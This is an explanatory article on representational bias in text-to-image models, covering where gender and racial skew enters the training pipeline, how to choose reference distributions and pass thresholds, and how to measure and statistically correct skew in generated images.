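# Representational bias in text-to-image models: telling dataset, model and training bias apart and reducing each

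## How a text-to-image system is built and where bias can enter

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL·E series and the image generator inside ChatGPT. Any prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified. "A photo of a doctor" gives no gender, age, skin tone or country, so the system has to fill them in. Because one picture reveals little about how it does this, it helps to generate a few hundred from the same prompt and count the men and women in them. Representational bias is unevenness in how often different groups appear, and in the traits and settings they appear with.

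A neutral prompt leaves the measured attribute open, as "a doctor" and "a happy person" do for gender. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that, for such prompts describing a single person, men made up 86% of the people in DALL·E 3's images and 79% of those from the newer 4o image generation. A skew is a measured difference between the shares in a set of images and a stated reference distribution, which can be equal shares, workforce statistics or the training data. Whether 79% is too high depends on that reference. It is 29 points above an equal share but might not exceed the share of men in the training images.

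A figure like 79% doesn't show what caused the skew, and finding the cause requires knowing the system's parts. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues prefer "systems" to "models" because text and image processing steps surround the central network and all of them affect the result, which makes it hard to tell which part is responsible for a skew.

### The parts and how developers train them

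Training starts with pairs of images and text. For the first Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists subsets of LAION-2B(en), a huge collection of web images with English descriptions. Such descriptions are often short and sometimes wrong, so many developers now use a machine to write new ones. For *Lens* (2026), Microsoft's team ran nine cleaning steps, including filters for sexual content, blur and low aesthetic scores, then used GPT-4.1 to describe each of the roughly 800 million remaining images in about 109 words. The developer MOSI.AI filtered far less for the model in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026). It removed only duplicates and AI-made pictures, which cut about 5 billion images to 3 billion, although some of its source collections had already been filtered. During training it used machine-written captions four times as often as the originals.

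These steps determine much of what a text-to-image model learns about the word "doctor". Suppose a web page shows a female doctor in a white coat above the words "our team". The model learns nothing about doctors from that pair. If a captioning model then describes her as a nurse, the text-to-image model learns to associate her image with "nurse" instead of "doctor".

The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide image generation. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained separately to match images with captions. This encoder is frozen, meaning that Stable Diffusion's own training doesn't change it. Lens and MOSS-Image use frozen language models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5-9B respectively. The rest of the system receives the word "doctor" as a list of numbers that reflects how the word appeared in the encoder's own training data. *Operationalizing Fairness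 in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an encoder that associates "doctor" mainly with men, which restricts the result before generation begins.

The image compressor saves computation. One half shrinks an image to a compact code, and the other half expands the code back into pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues trained their generator on such codes so that it would not have to model details that viewers cannot perceive. Stable Diffusion v1 compresses a 512-by-512 image with three colour values per pixel into a 64-by-64 grid with four values per cell, reducing about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000. The compression loses information, as CompVis acknowledge. The compressor never receives the prompt, so it cannot link "doctor" to men. But if it reproduces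 some skin tones or facial features badly, they will come out badly whatever the prompt. Lens and MOSS-Image both use the compressor from a third system, FLUX.2, so they share whatever weaknesses it has.

That leaves the denoising network, which turns noise into an image step by step. In Lens it is the only one of these parts that Microsoft trained during the main training run. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the basic recipe in a few lines. Take a training image, or its compact code, and call it *z*₀. Pick a step *t* at random between 1 and 1,000. Mix in random noise *ε*:

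*z*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *z*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

Here *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so the image fades as *t* grows. The network receives the noisy result and the step number, estimates the noise, and has its weights adjusted to shrink the squared error. A text-to-image system also supplies the encoded caption *c*, which makes the error

‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²

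where *ε̂* is the network's estimate. Then the procedure repeats with another image. The caption enters through cross-attention, a mechanism that Rombach and colleagues built into the network: at several layers, the network compares each region of the image with each piece of the caption and draws most on the pieces that match best.

That error has no term for gender, but the network's estimates still depend on the shares of men and women in the data. When noise hides nearly all of an image, the estimate with the smallest squared error corresponds to an average over all the images that could be underneath, given the caption. If eight in ten images captioned as doctors show men, that average is weighted towards images of men. In theory, a network with perfect estimates would generate doctors in the same eight-to-two ratio, because the procedure aims to produce samples that match the data.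 Real networks are imperfect and can produce a larger skew than comparable training images have, which is called amplification.

Developers do not always aim for the closest statistical match either. A strict derivation would weight the error at each step, but the formula above leaves those weights out. Ho and colleagues found that omitting them gave clearly better-looking images and a slightly worse statistical fit to the data. Their result concerned small pictures with no captions and is not evidence about demographic shares, but it shows that image quality and faithfulness to the data were separate goals from early on. Many newer systems, including Lens, use a variant called flow matching, in which the network learns a direction of travel between noise and image. Smith and colleagues regard the sources of bias as structurally the same in both methods.

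Training usually continues after this stage. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of images. Stable Diffusion v1-2, for example, went through another 515,000 steps on images with a predicted aesthetic score above 5, more than the 431,000 steps that v1-1 had received in total. In preference tuning, the generator makes images, a reward model rates them or they are rated against written criteria, and training pushes the generator towards whatever rated well. Microsoft's team did this for Lens with roughly 8,000 prompts and found that quality fell on some kinds of request unless the prompts covered the original range of training material. These later rounds can change how a model depicts doctors even if nobody had doctors in mind.

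### From random noise to a finished product

To generate the doctor, the system starts from a grid of random noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of the estimated noise, and the cycle repeats. In the version by Ho and colleagues, the program also adds a little fresh noise at every step but the last. They used 1,000 steps; *Lens* uses 20 by default, and a faster version uses four. The second half of the compressor then turns the final code into pixels. Different starting noise produces a different doctor. Users of many systems can also set the number of steps and the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image, without changing what the network has learned.

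Finished products often rewrite the user's prompt before passing it to the image model. *Lens* has a "reasoner", by default GPT-5.5, that expands vague requests into detailed prompts, and Microsoft's team calls such rewriting standard practice. MOSS-Image uses GPT-6 for the same job. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that uses reasoning and web search to develop a basic prompt. If a rewriter turns "a photo of a doctor" into a request for a grey-haired man with a stethoscope, and the image model draws one as instructed, the bias comes from the rewriter.

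Products also block some requests and images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request before generation and a monitor that inspects the image before the user sees it. If such checks blocked images of one group more often than images of another, they would change the groups' shares of the images that users see.

### Systems that generate images token by token

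Some current systems do not denoise, or do not only denoise. An autoregressive model builds an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence. Each token stands for a small patch of the image and comes from a fixed set of codes. In the simplest form, which *Progressive Checkerboards for Autoregressive Multiscale Image Generation* (2026) sets out, the probability of a whole image is a chain:

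P(*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = P(*z*₁) · P(*z*₂ | *z*₁) · … · P(*z*ₙ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ₋₁)

The model draws one token at a time from these probabilities, and a decoder converts the sequence into pixels. If the early tokens of the doctor suggest a beard, the later ones have to fit a bearded face. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) points out that in standard training the model sees only the true preceding tokens of real images, while during generation it relies on tokens it has already drawn. The sequence can therefore diverge from every image in the training set.

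OpenAI moved from diffusion in DALL·E to autoregressive generation in 4o image generation, which is built into the same model that handles the conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), one neural network processes text, sound and images. The share of men fell from 86% to 79% with this switch, but the two products come from different years and differ in much besides architecture, so we can't conclude from these figures that the new method caused the improvement.

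This difference affects whether published findings apply to a given system. *LightFair* (2025) traces part of Stable Diffusion's skew to the text encoder and reports that the denoising network then increases it. That result may not carry over to a model that runs text and images through a single network, because it may have no separate encoder to test or replace. Mixed designs are also possible. A sample picture on OpenAI's launch page for 4o image generation shows a whiteboard on which tokens pass through a transformer and then a diffusion stage before they become pixels. The picture is a playful demonstration and may not show the real design, and the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 does not describe the architecture. Outsiders can measure the skew in the images these products make, but can only guess which component causes it.

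### Dataset bias, model bias and training bias

Dataset bias is skew present in the image-text pairs after collection, filtering and captioning. For example, CompVis reports that Stable Diffusion v1 learned from images with mainly English descriptions, so communities that use other languages contributed too little, and white and Western cultures often became the default.

Model bias is skew that the system's components and structure add, including any ready-made parts the developers used. For example, a small training set might show as many female doctors as male ones, while a frozen text encoder represents "doctor" with numbers close to those for "man". The denoising network then gets a male-leaning signal that the training images do not support. Many balanced examples could teach it to correct for this, but a handful probably would not.

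Training bias is skew that the training procedure adds through its objective, its weighting of examples, fine-tuning or preference tuning. Suppose a generator draws male and female doctors equally often, and preference tuning then uses a scorer that rates the images of men higher. The share of men rises, even though the original image-text pairs and the system's components are the same.

Generation settings and prompt rewriting fit none of these definitions because they act on a network after its training is over, so any diagnosis needs to treat them separately. An operator can change the guidance scale or the rewriter's instructions without retraining anything, and a test of a finished product measures the rewriter and the generator together. Microsoft's team reports quality scores for Lens both with and without the reasoner to keep comparisons fair. Anyone measuring a skew has the same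 reason to report both results.

### What else "bias" can mean

Technical papers also use "bias" in two further senses that do not refer to who appears in a picture. One is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others. No system could learn from a limited number of examples without such preferences. When Rombach and colleagues praise the "inductive bias" of their network, they mean that its structure suits data laid out in space, where neighbouring points tend to belong together. Later in the paper, they use the word in its social sense when they warn that deep learning tends to "reproduce or exacerbate biases that are already present in the data".

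In statistics, bias is systematic error, a tendency to miss the true value in the same direction on average. Diffusion research uses a related term, "exposure bias", for a mismatch between training and generation much like the one in token-by-token systems. The network trains on real images with noise added but generates from its own imperfect intermediate results, so errors build up. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of bias amplification, cites papers on both exposure bias and gender stereotypes. OpenAI puts its gender and race figures under the heading "Statistical Bias", although they describe social skew.

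Researchers also disagree on names for the places where social skew arises. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found differing definitions, most of which describe a tendency in the finished images, such as showing one gender too often for an occupation. Used this way, "model bias" covers skew from any source, from the web pages behind the training data to the last generation setting. Smith and colleagues sort biases largely by how they appear in the output, with types such as stereotyping and amplification, so a single type can have several origins. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) names the training data as the root cause and places the amplification "during the training phase". However, it attributes the amplification to the denoising process drifting towards the most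 common kinds of image, and denoising is how the system generates images.

Even with fixed definitions, whether a bias counts as dataset bias or model bias depends on which training run one examines. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder of their 2021 text-to-image model together with the denoising network, on captioned images from LAION. If that encoder came to link "doctor" with men because the captions did, the link was dataset bias. Stable Diffusion instead reused CLIP's pretrained text encoder. The same link in CLIP counts as model bias for Stable Diffusion, but an auditor of CLIP would look for its source in CLIP's own training data. When a captioning model writes the training captions, its biases enter the new system as part of the dataset.

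GPT-OSS is the text encoder of Lens, and Microsoft's team points out that it can also serve as the reasoner, which expands the prompt, without extra memory. If it does both jobs, an association between doctors and men inside GPT-OSS could affect the picture twice, as model bias when it encodes the prompt and as a rewriting effect when it expands the prompt.

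## Why every dataset and model is biased, and how to choose a standard

Finding that the link between "doctor" and men comes from GPT-OSS, or from any other component, does not settle how many of the generated doctors should be women. We can't rely on an unbiased system to get the number right, because no such system can exist. Every dataset is a selection, every model has to guess beyond its examples, and every picture shows details that the prompt left out.

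### Why no system is free of bias

A dataset holds a finite number of images picked by some procedure. Flickr users upload the photos they like, and Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages, collects what people chose to publish. Even a random sample of all the world's photographs would overrepresent the people who are photographed most often.

In 2011 the computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested how distinctive such selections are with a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a program has to identify the collection an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a network on a million images from each, and it correctly identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When they drew several pretend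 datasets from a single real one, the network could only memorise individual images.

Much of that 84.7% may have little to do with what the images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the collections differ in typical image size, and that resizing every image to a common format leaves faint traces of the original size. When they gave trained classifiers meaningless computer-generated textures 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. They also grouped the real images by content, without using dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

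Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the content of these collections differs far less than the earlier figure suggests. That is probably right, but their grouping test sorts images by their most prominent differences, such as dogs versus beaches. It could miss a difference between two collections that cover the same subjects with different shares of women. Neither test measures social skew. Liu and He give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but covers almost nothing of the world. Three web collections can also closely resemble one another while all differing from the world's population.

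A model then has to generalize beyond its examples, which requires inductive bias, as Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Suppose a program must learn from labelled examples which objects are cups, and it accepts any rule that fits them. For every fitting rule that classifies a new object as a cup, another rule fits the examples equally well and classifies it as something else. The program can therefore decide only if it prefers some rules to others, such as simple rules to complicated ones.

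Something similar holds for image generators. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what a denoising network would do if it minimised its error perfectly on a finite set of training images *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. Its best guess at the clean image behind a noisy one, *z*ₜ, is a weighted average of the training images:

*ẑ*₀ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*z*ₜ − √*a*ₜ · *x*ᵢ‖² / 2(1 − *a*ₜ))

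Each weight *w*ᵢ is the probability that the current noisy picture was made by adding noise to training image *i*. During generation, the training image closest to the current picture gains weight. This moves the picture closer to that image, which raises the image's weight again. By the end, one training image has nearly all the weight, and the network produces a copy of it.

This perfect network would keep the dataset's shares of men and women, but it would be useless as a generator because it would only return its training images. Kamb and Ganguli found that simple convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image, make new pictures because their design rules out the perfect solution. Such a network works on a small neighbourhood around each pixel and treats all neighbourhoods alike, wherever they are in the image, so it combines patches from many training images. A theory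 based on these two properties closely predicted the outputs of small trained networks, with a median *r*² of at least 0.94 on four image collections (1 would be a perfect match). It was less accurate, at 0.77, for a network that also used attention. Neither property concerns gender, but a model that no longer copies its training images is not guaranteed to keep the dataset's shares.

Prompts also leave details unspecified, about objects as well as people. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of "a man counting money in a car", which does not specify the currency or which side the steering wheel is on. English also lets a writer mention "a boss addressing workers" without giving anyone's gender. A model is likely to fill in such details from correlations in its training data.

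One way around this is to show less detail, since a stick figure or a person facing away can leave gender as open as the prompt did. Hutchinson and colleagues call this approach "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". It is little use to someone who wants a photo of a face. Their other approach, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is to generate a set of images that covers the possible readings of the prompt. They expect this to be more practical in general, but they leave open which possibilities the set should cover.

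No choice of shares is neutral either. Equal shares depend on the list of groups, so women get half the images if the list has two genders and a third if it has three. Workforce figures reflect who could enter a profession in the past. Matching the training images means accepting the choices of everyone who took, uploaded and filtered them, and leaving the model unadjusted means accepting whatever it learned.

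### Unavoidable bias does not excuse a particular skew

Developers can still do something about skew, because the argument so far does not determine how large a skew is or which group it favours, and both vary a great deal. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from TikTok, ran the same prompts through nine models and scored gender skew from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (images of one gender only). The averages ranged from 0.36 for DALL·E 3 to 0.87 for RealisticVision v6.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. For a single prompt, those scores would mean splits of 68 to 32 and about 94 to 6. All nine models learned from finite data and had to fill in the same open prompts, so the general argument cannot explain why their scores differ.

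Some skews are also hard to defend under any plausible reference distribution. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which Stable Diffusion gave more than 80% of "inmates" dark skin, although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. That is higher than both the real share and an even split between light and dark skin.

### Equal shares, real-world shares and equal quality

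Demographic parity means groups appear in equal shares, so half of the doctors pictured should be women. The best argument for it is that "a doctor" names a role open to everyone, and copying today's workforce would carry past exclusion into new pictures. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) appeals to a similar idea, aiming for images that reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse".

Parity also works when there are no usable statistics, as with friendly people, and it can replace statistics that are a poor guide. For the prompt "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, use equal shares of six skin tones as the target instead of US arrest records, because such records partly reflect policing patterns.

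The main objection to equal shares is that they can misinform. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed what people believed about the make-up of real groups. If so, seeing many images with equal numbers of men and women could lead viewers to think that a mostly male profession is already balanced.

Parity on one attribute can also hide an imbalance on another. Half of the generated doctors might be women, but with all the women young and all the men old. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) measures this imbalance as the largest gap between the generated images and the reference across a chosen family of groups. On a handful of occupations, a method that corrected only gender cut the gender gap from 1.18 to 0.27, where 0 is a perfect match. For combinations of gender, age and race, the same method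 cut the gap only from 1.89 to 1.32. Balancing every combination is unrealistic, because 27 attributes already produce more than 7 billion groups.

Proportional representation means that shares match a real population, such as a country's doctors. Its strength is accuracy. A publisher illustrating a report on the medical workforce has good reason to want pictures that resemble that workforce, and anyone can check the reference against published figures. One difficulty is choosing the population, since a prompt in English might come from Nigeria or Canada, whose workforces may look different. Another is that the statistics may not measure what pictures show. Labour statistics usually record race or ethnicity, while an image shows skin tone, and Nizam and Davis do not claim that matching one would match the other. Finally, accurate shares can preserve an injustice. If a profession kept women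 out for decades, its current figures reflect that exclusion, and a developer may not want to reproduce them in every picture of the job.

How biased a system appears depends on the reference it is compared with. Suppose that 30% of the doctors a system generates are women. This figure and those below are invented.

| Reference distribution | Women in the reference | Skew in the generated images |
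|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too few women |
| Doctors in country A | 35% | 5 points too few women |
| Doctors in country B | 60% | 30 points too few women |
| Training images captioned as doctors | 20% | 10 points too many women |

The same images contain less than an equal share of women, but a larger share than the training images did. A critic who compares them with an equal split could correctly object that women are under-represented, and the developer, comparing them with the training data, could correctly reply that the model had not amplified the skew in that data.

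Google's team reports the percentage of prompts for which every generated image falls into one category, such as all men. This is a weaker standard that doesn't fix exact shares. It catches the most extreme cases, but the result depends on how many images the team generates per prompt. A model that draws a woman one time in ten will produce ten men in a row about 35% of the time, but fifty in a row only about 0.5% of the time. The measure does look at each prompt separately, so it would catch a model that always drew doctors as men and nurses as women, which would look perfectly balanced in an average over the two prompts.

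Equal quality across groups, which Smith and colleagues call performance parity, requires that a prompt for "a female doctor" produce a picture as good and as faithful as a prompt for "a male doctor". This is the easiest of the three standards to defend, because it requires no view on who should appear by default, and users who specify an attribute should get it. Models do not always meet this standard. In the TikTok study, they rarely got a requested gender wrong, but skin tone did not match the prompt 49% to 75% of the time, according to an automatic classifier.

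An equal-quality standard doesn't cover neutral prompts. A system could meet it by drawing excellent female doctors on request, yet never draw one when the prompt doesn't specify gender. A developer could also equalise quality by making the better images worse, which helps nobody. Smith and colleagues add that most studies of this kind treat any gap above zero as a failure without allowing for uncertainty, so they cannot separate unfairness from noise. Equal quality therefore works best alongside a standard for shares.

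### When the prompt supplies a context

Jung and colleagues argue that the right reference depends on the prompt. For "an image of a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete", they would not penalise a system for showing only men, because only men played in that tournament. They also mention that Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse.

Their worked example is the prompt "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early American computer whose six programmers were women. They measured how far two sets of generated images were from an equal gender split and from the top 100 Google Images results for the prompt. Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew mostly men and was 0.40 from an equal split and 0.69 from the search results. A version corrected for gender balance came within 0.03 of an equal split but was still 0.32 from the search results. The correction made the images more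 balanced but not historically accurate.

Jung and colleagues' numbers don't fit their description of the search results as a women-only reference. A nearly balanced set of images should be about 0.5 or more away from a set containing only women. The gap of 0.32 suggests that the search results included a fair number of men, or that the classifier mistook some women for men. Either way, the reference was less accurate than the historical record it stood for. Jung and colleagues name the choice of reference as a main challenge for their method.

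The case for following context is strongest when the prompt picks out particular people or an event, such as the programmers of the ENIAC, because the image can match the historical record. That record is much less help with "a programmer", and a developer who treated every occupation as a context with its own natural shares would be back at proportional representation. A prompt that names a country falls in between. "A doctor in Japan" is a good reason to use Japanese figures for ethnicity, since the prompt asks for that place, but whether to also copy the share of women among Japanese doctors is as disputed as it is when no country is named.

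### Setting a target and a pass mark

Smith and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply a standard. With target fairness, researchers name an ideal, such as equal shares, and measure how far the images are from it. With threshold fairness, they also state how large a deviation is acceptable, so the result is a pass or a fail. Target fairness is enough for exploring a model or comparing several, but Smith and colleagues want threshold fairness whenever someone claims that a system is fair or ready for release. Otherwise, a developer who raises the share of women from 10% to 20% can present that improvement as proof that the system is fair.

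Jin and colleagues provide one of the few thresholds in this field. In their rule, a group passes if its share lies within 20% of the expected share:

|*n*/*N* − *p*| ≤ 0.2 · *p*

Here *n* is the number of images showing the group, *N* the total and *p* the expected share. If the standard is equal shares for two genders, 40% to 60% passes, so the hypothetical system with 30% women fails. If the standard is instead country A, where women are 35% of doctors, the passing range is 28% to 42% and the same system passes.

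That pass might be due to chance. If the 30% came from 100 images, random variation alone gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the system's true share could plausibly be 25%, which would fail. This is why Smith and colleagues want the decision rule to take uncertainty into account.

The 20% figure also needs justification. Jin and colleagues took it from the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use as a rough test for discrimination in hiring. As they describe the rule, two groups differ substantially if one count is less than four-fifths of the other. But their version allows a 40–60 split, even though 40 is only two-thirds of 60. Applying the rule directly to the two groups would allow only about 44% to 56%. It is also unclear why a tolerance designed for hiring should suit pictures. The choice made little difference to their overall result because all nine models'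 average scores were well outside the limit, but it would matter for a model close to it.

Papers give even less justification for the targets themselves. Smith and colleagues criticise the papers they reviewed for leaving precise ideals, such as a 50–50 gender split, "largely undefended". Choosing a target is a value judgement, and the target may conflict with other aims. Researchers can also come to treat the target as an end in itself, though a system may reach 50–50 and still serve one group badly. Smith and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose a target and what trade-offs it involves.

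Nizam and Davis offer a partial solution. Their system lets the user choose a target, or has a language model look up population figures and record its sources and confidence. It then divides the images among more specific prompts in the target proportions. For skin-tone targets, they measure success by adding up the squared differences between the shares obtained and the shares requested. Making the target explicit lets other people dispute it, but doesn't ensure that it is a good one. As a stress test, they also tried targets that gave most or all of the images to a single group, and a system that met such a target exactly would get a perfect score.

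A defence of a standard has to start with what the images are for. Equal shares suit a recruitment campaign meant to show that medicine is open to everyone, while workforce shares suit an illustration of who practises it now. A general-purpose product serves both uses, and the prompt "a doctor" doesn't indicate which one the user has in mind, so the developer has to pick a default and give reasons for it. The developer should also settle the groups, the reference and the tolerance before looking at any results, because someone who has already seen the 30% can usually find a population that makes it acceptable.

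## Measuring the skew in generated images

After choosing the groups, the reference distribution and the tolerance, an auditor writes several neutral prompts, fixes and records the settings, generates many images from different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise), and labels the attribute in each image. The auditor then calculates each group's share, with its margin of error, and compares it with the reference. A poor choice of prompt or labelling tool can shift the result by tens of percentage points.

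### Prompts, settings and the number of images

One prompt cannot stand for all neutral prompts, because wordings that look interchangeable often are not. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four such prompts 400 times each through OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, adding only the word "photorealistic". An automatic face-analysis program labelled these shares of the images as men:

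| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

With 400 images per prompt, chance accounts for at most about 5 points either way, so GPT Image 1.5 does respond differently to these words. An auditor who tried only "someone" would have reported a skew towards women. Pooling all 1,600 images gives 70.6% men with a margin of error of about 2 points, but that margin applies only to these four prompts, and a fifth could easily give a result 40 points away. To generalise about neutral prompts, an auditor needs to test many of them and use a margin of error that reflects the variation between prompts as well as between images.

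Different prompts may also explain why results differ between audits of the same model. OpenAI reported 86% men for DALL·E 3, whereas *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found about as many women as men in the model's pictures of 151 occupations.

Klassert and colleagues also compared English and German prompts. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images, 68% of faces were labelled white with English prompts and 97% with German ones. Neutral prompts can also be hard to write in German. "Buchhalter" is the masculine word for an accountant, but writers often use it for accountants of any gender. With prompts of this kind, more than 80% of the people generated by two of the five models were men. Some of that skew may come from a literal reading of the masculine form. Prompts that described the job instead of naming it, or that asked for a group, gave less skewed results in every model.

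Settings alone can change the skew, so the record of settings should include the exact prompt, the model version, the date and the image size. It should also include the seeds, the number of steps and the guidance scale where the system exposes them. This record is never complete for a commercial product. Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether DALL·E 2 was altering or filtering their prompts, or whether they were using the same model on different days.

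Auditors often add style instructions to make faces easier to label. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for one person facing the camera in the style of an ID photo. Its results therefore describe ID photos of lawyers, which may differ from what a user gets by asking for "a lawyer". A small extra run without the style instructions would show whether they change the results.

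Auditors then have to divide their budget between more prompts and more images per prompt. Mucher and colleagues list earlier audits that range from 6 images for each of 1,016 prompts to 10,000 images for each of 40. If the true split is even, the margin of error is about 40 percentage points with 6 images, 10 with 100 and 1 with 10,000. Six images therefore show almost nothing about a single occupation, but six for each of a thousand prompts can still give a good overall average. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used large numbers of both, generating 200 images from each of five models for 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and contact with people, and men in technical or physical work.

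### From a count to a corrected share

Suppose a labelling model finds 18 women in 100 images of doctors. Another 100 images would give a different count, so the estimate should have a confidence interval. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval is about 11% to 27%. If the true share were 11%, a count of 18 or more would occur 2.5% of the time. If it were 27%, a count of 18 or fewer would be equally rare.

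That interval assumes that every label is right. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, drop this assumption. Let *p* be the true share of women, *a*_w the probability that the labelling model recognises a woman as a woman, and *a*_m the probability that it recognises a man as a man. The share it labels as women is then, on average,

*q* = *p* · *a*_w + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *a*_m)

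The first term is the women it labels correctly and the second is the men it mistakes for women. Solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* − (1 − *a*_m)) / (*a*_w + *a*_m − 1)

If the labelling model is right 95% of the time for each gender and labels 18% of the images as women, the corrected share of women is (0.18 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 14.4%. As a check, in 100 images with that share, the model on average correctly labels 13.7 of the 14.4 women and mislabels 4.3 of the 85.6 men as women, for a total of 18.

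The same correction turns the interval into roughly 7% to 24%. Even this is too narrow, because it treats the 95% accuracy as exactly known. If the model recognised only 90% of men, the corrected share would fall to 9.4%. The auditor therefore needs to measure accuracy separately for each gender, preferably on hand-labelled images from the same generator, since a model that does well on ordinary photographs may do worse on generated ones. If the corrected share comes out below zero, mislabelled men could account for all the women counted.

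If the auditor's reference is equal shares, 14.4% is about 36 points too low, and the whole interval lies below the 40% that Jin and colleagues' rule would accept. If the reference is an invented workforce in which 20% of doctors are women, the gap is about 6 points, but it could be due to chance because 20% lies inside the interval.

Without the correction, the gap from equal shares would have looked smaller, at 32 points. A labelling model that mislabels men and women at the same rate always makes the gap look smaller. If it mislabels one gender more often, it can make the gap look smaller or larger.

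Labelling errors are large enough to affect published findings. Teo and colleagues collected hand labels for about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. With a labelling model that was about 97% accurate, the measured gender share for one face generator was off by 4.98% of its true value. Their correction reduced that error to 0.62%. They point out that three earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 2.35% or less, which is smaller than the uncorrected error.

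### What the labels mean and what they miss

A generated figure has no actual gender identity or ethnicity, so a label only records how it looks to a person or a program, and viewers do not always agree. Mucher and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sort faces into white, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and other, and two members of the team labelled 300 of the same images. Agreement, measured with kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.786 between the two people and 0.715 on average between each person and Gemini. For the Hispanic label it was only 0.463, and Gemini often chose that label for faces the people considered white. Hispanic people can have any skin colour or features, so the correction formula has no true label to correct towards for a generated face.

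Most labelling tools also recognise only two genders, so they never count anyone as non-binary. Luccioni and colleagues avoided labelling individual faces by gender or ethnicity. They generated 2,040 images from prompts that stated a gender and an ethnicity, sorted them into 24 clusters by appearance, and checked which clusters their images of 146 professions fell into. The results are harder to interpret, however, because a cluster can mix several of the stated groups.

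A labelling model can also share the generator's bias. If both have learned to associate doctors with men, the labelling model may label a short-haired woman in a white coat as a man. An average accuracy of 95% would hide these errors, because they would be concentrated in the images that go against the stereotype. Accuracy therefore needs to be checked separately for each kind of prompt, especially for female doctors and male nurses.

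In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied how attractive 27 systems make people when the prompt doesn't mention looks. Their main automatic scorer rated generated white faces 0.61 standard deviations above generated Black faces. Because the scorer itself might have favoured white faces, they also applied it to photographs of real people, where the gap was 0.23. Unless the scorer treats generated faces differently from photographs, its own bias can't explain why the gap was larger in generated images.

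Human raters reported that the gap between Midjourney's faces and photographs grew from 0.97 points on a seven-point scale in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8. Automatic scores showed the gap shrinking over the same versions, from 0.88 standard deviations above photographs to 0.36.

Some generated images have no clear gender label. For *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people label 6,000 images from three models. The labellers could not determine the gender in about 12% of them, usually because the picture showed several people, nobody, or no visible face. Some automatic tools label such images anyway, and others discard too many clear ones. A version of CLIP that kept only its most confident labels discarded 80.9% of the clear images and overestimated one model's gender bias by 26.95%, perhaps because the people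 in the images it kept were the most stereotypical. Lyu and colleagues came within 0.47% to 1.23% of the hand-labelled result by using a face detector to remove images with no face or several faces, then using CLIP to label the gender in the rest.

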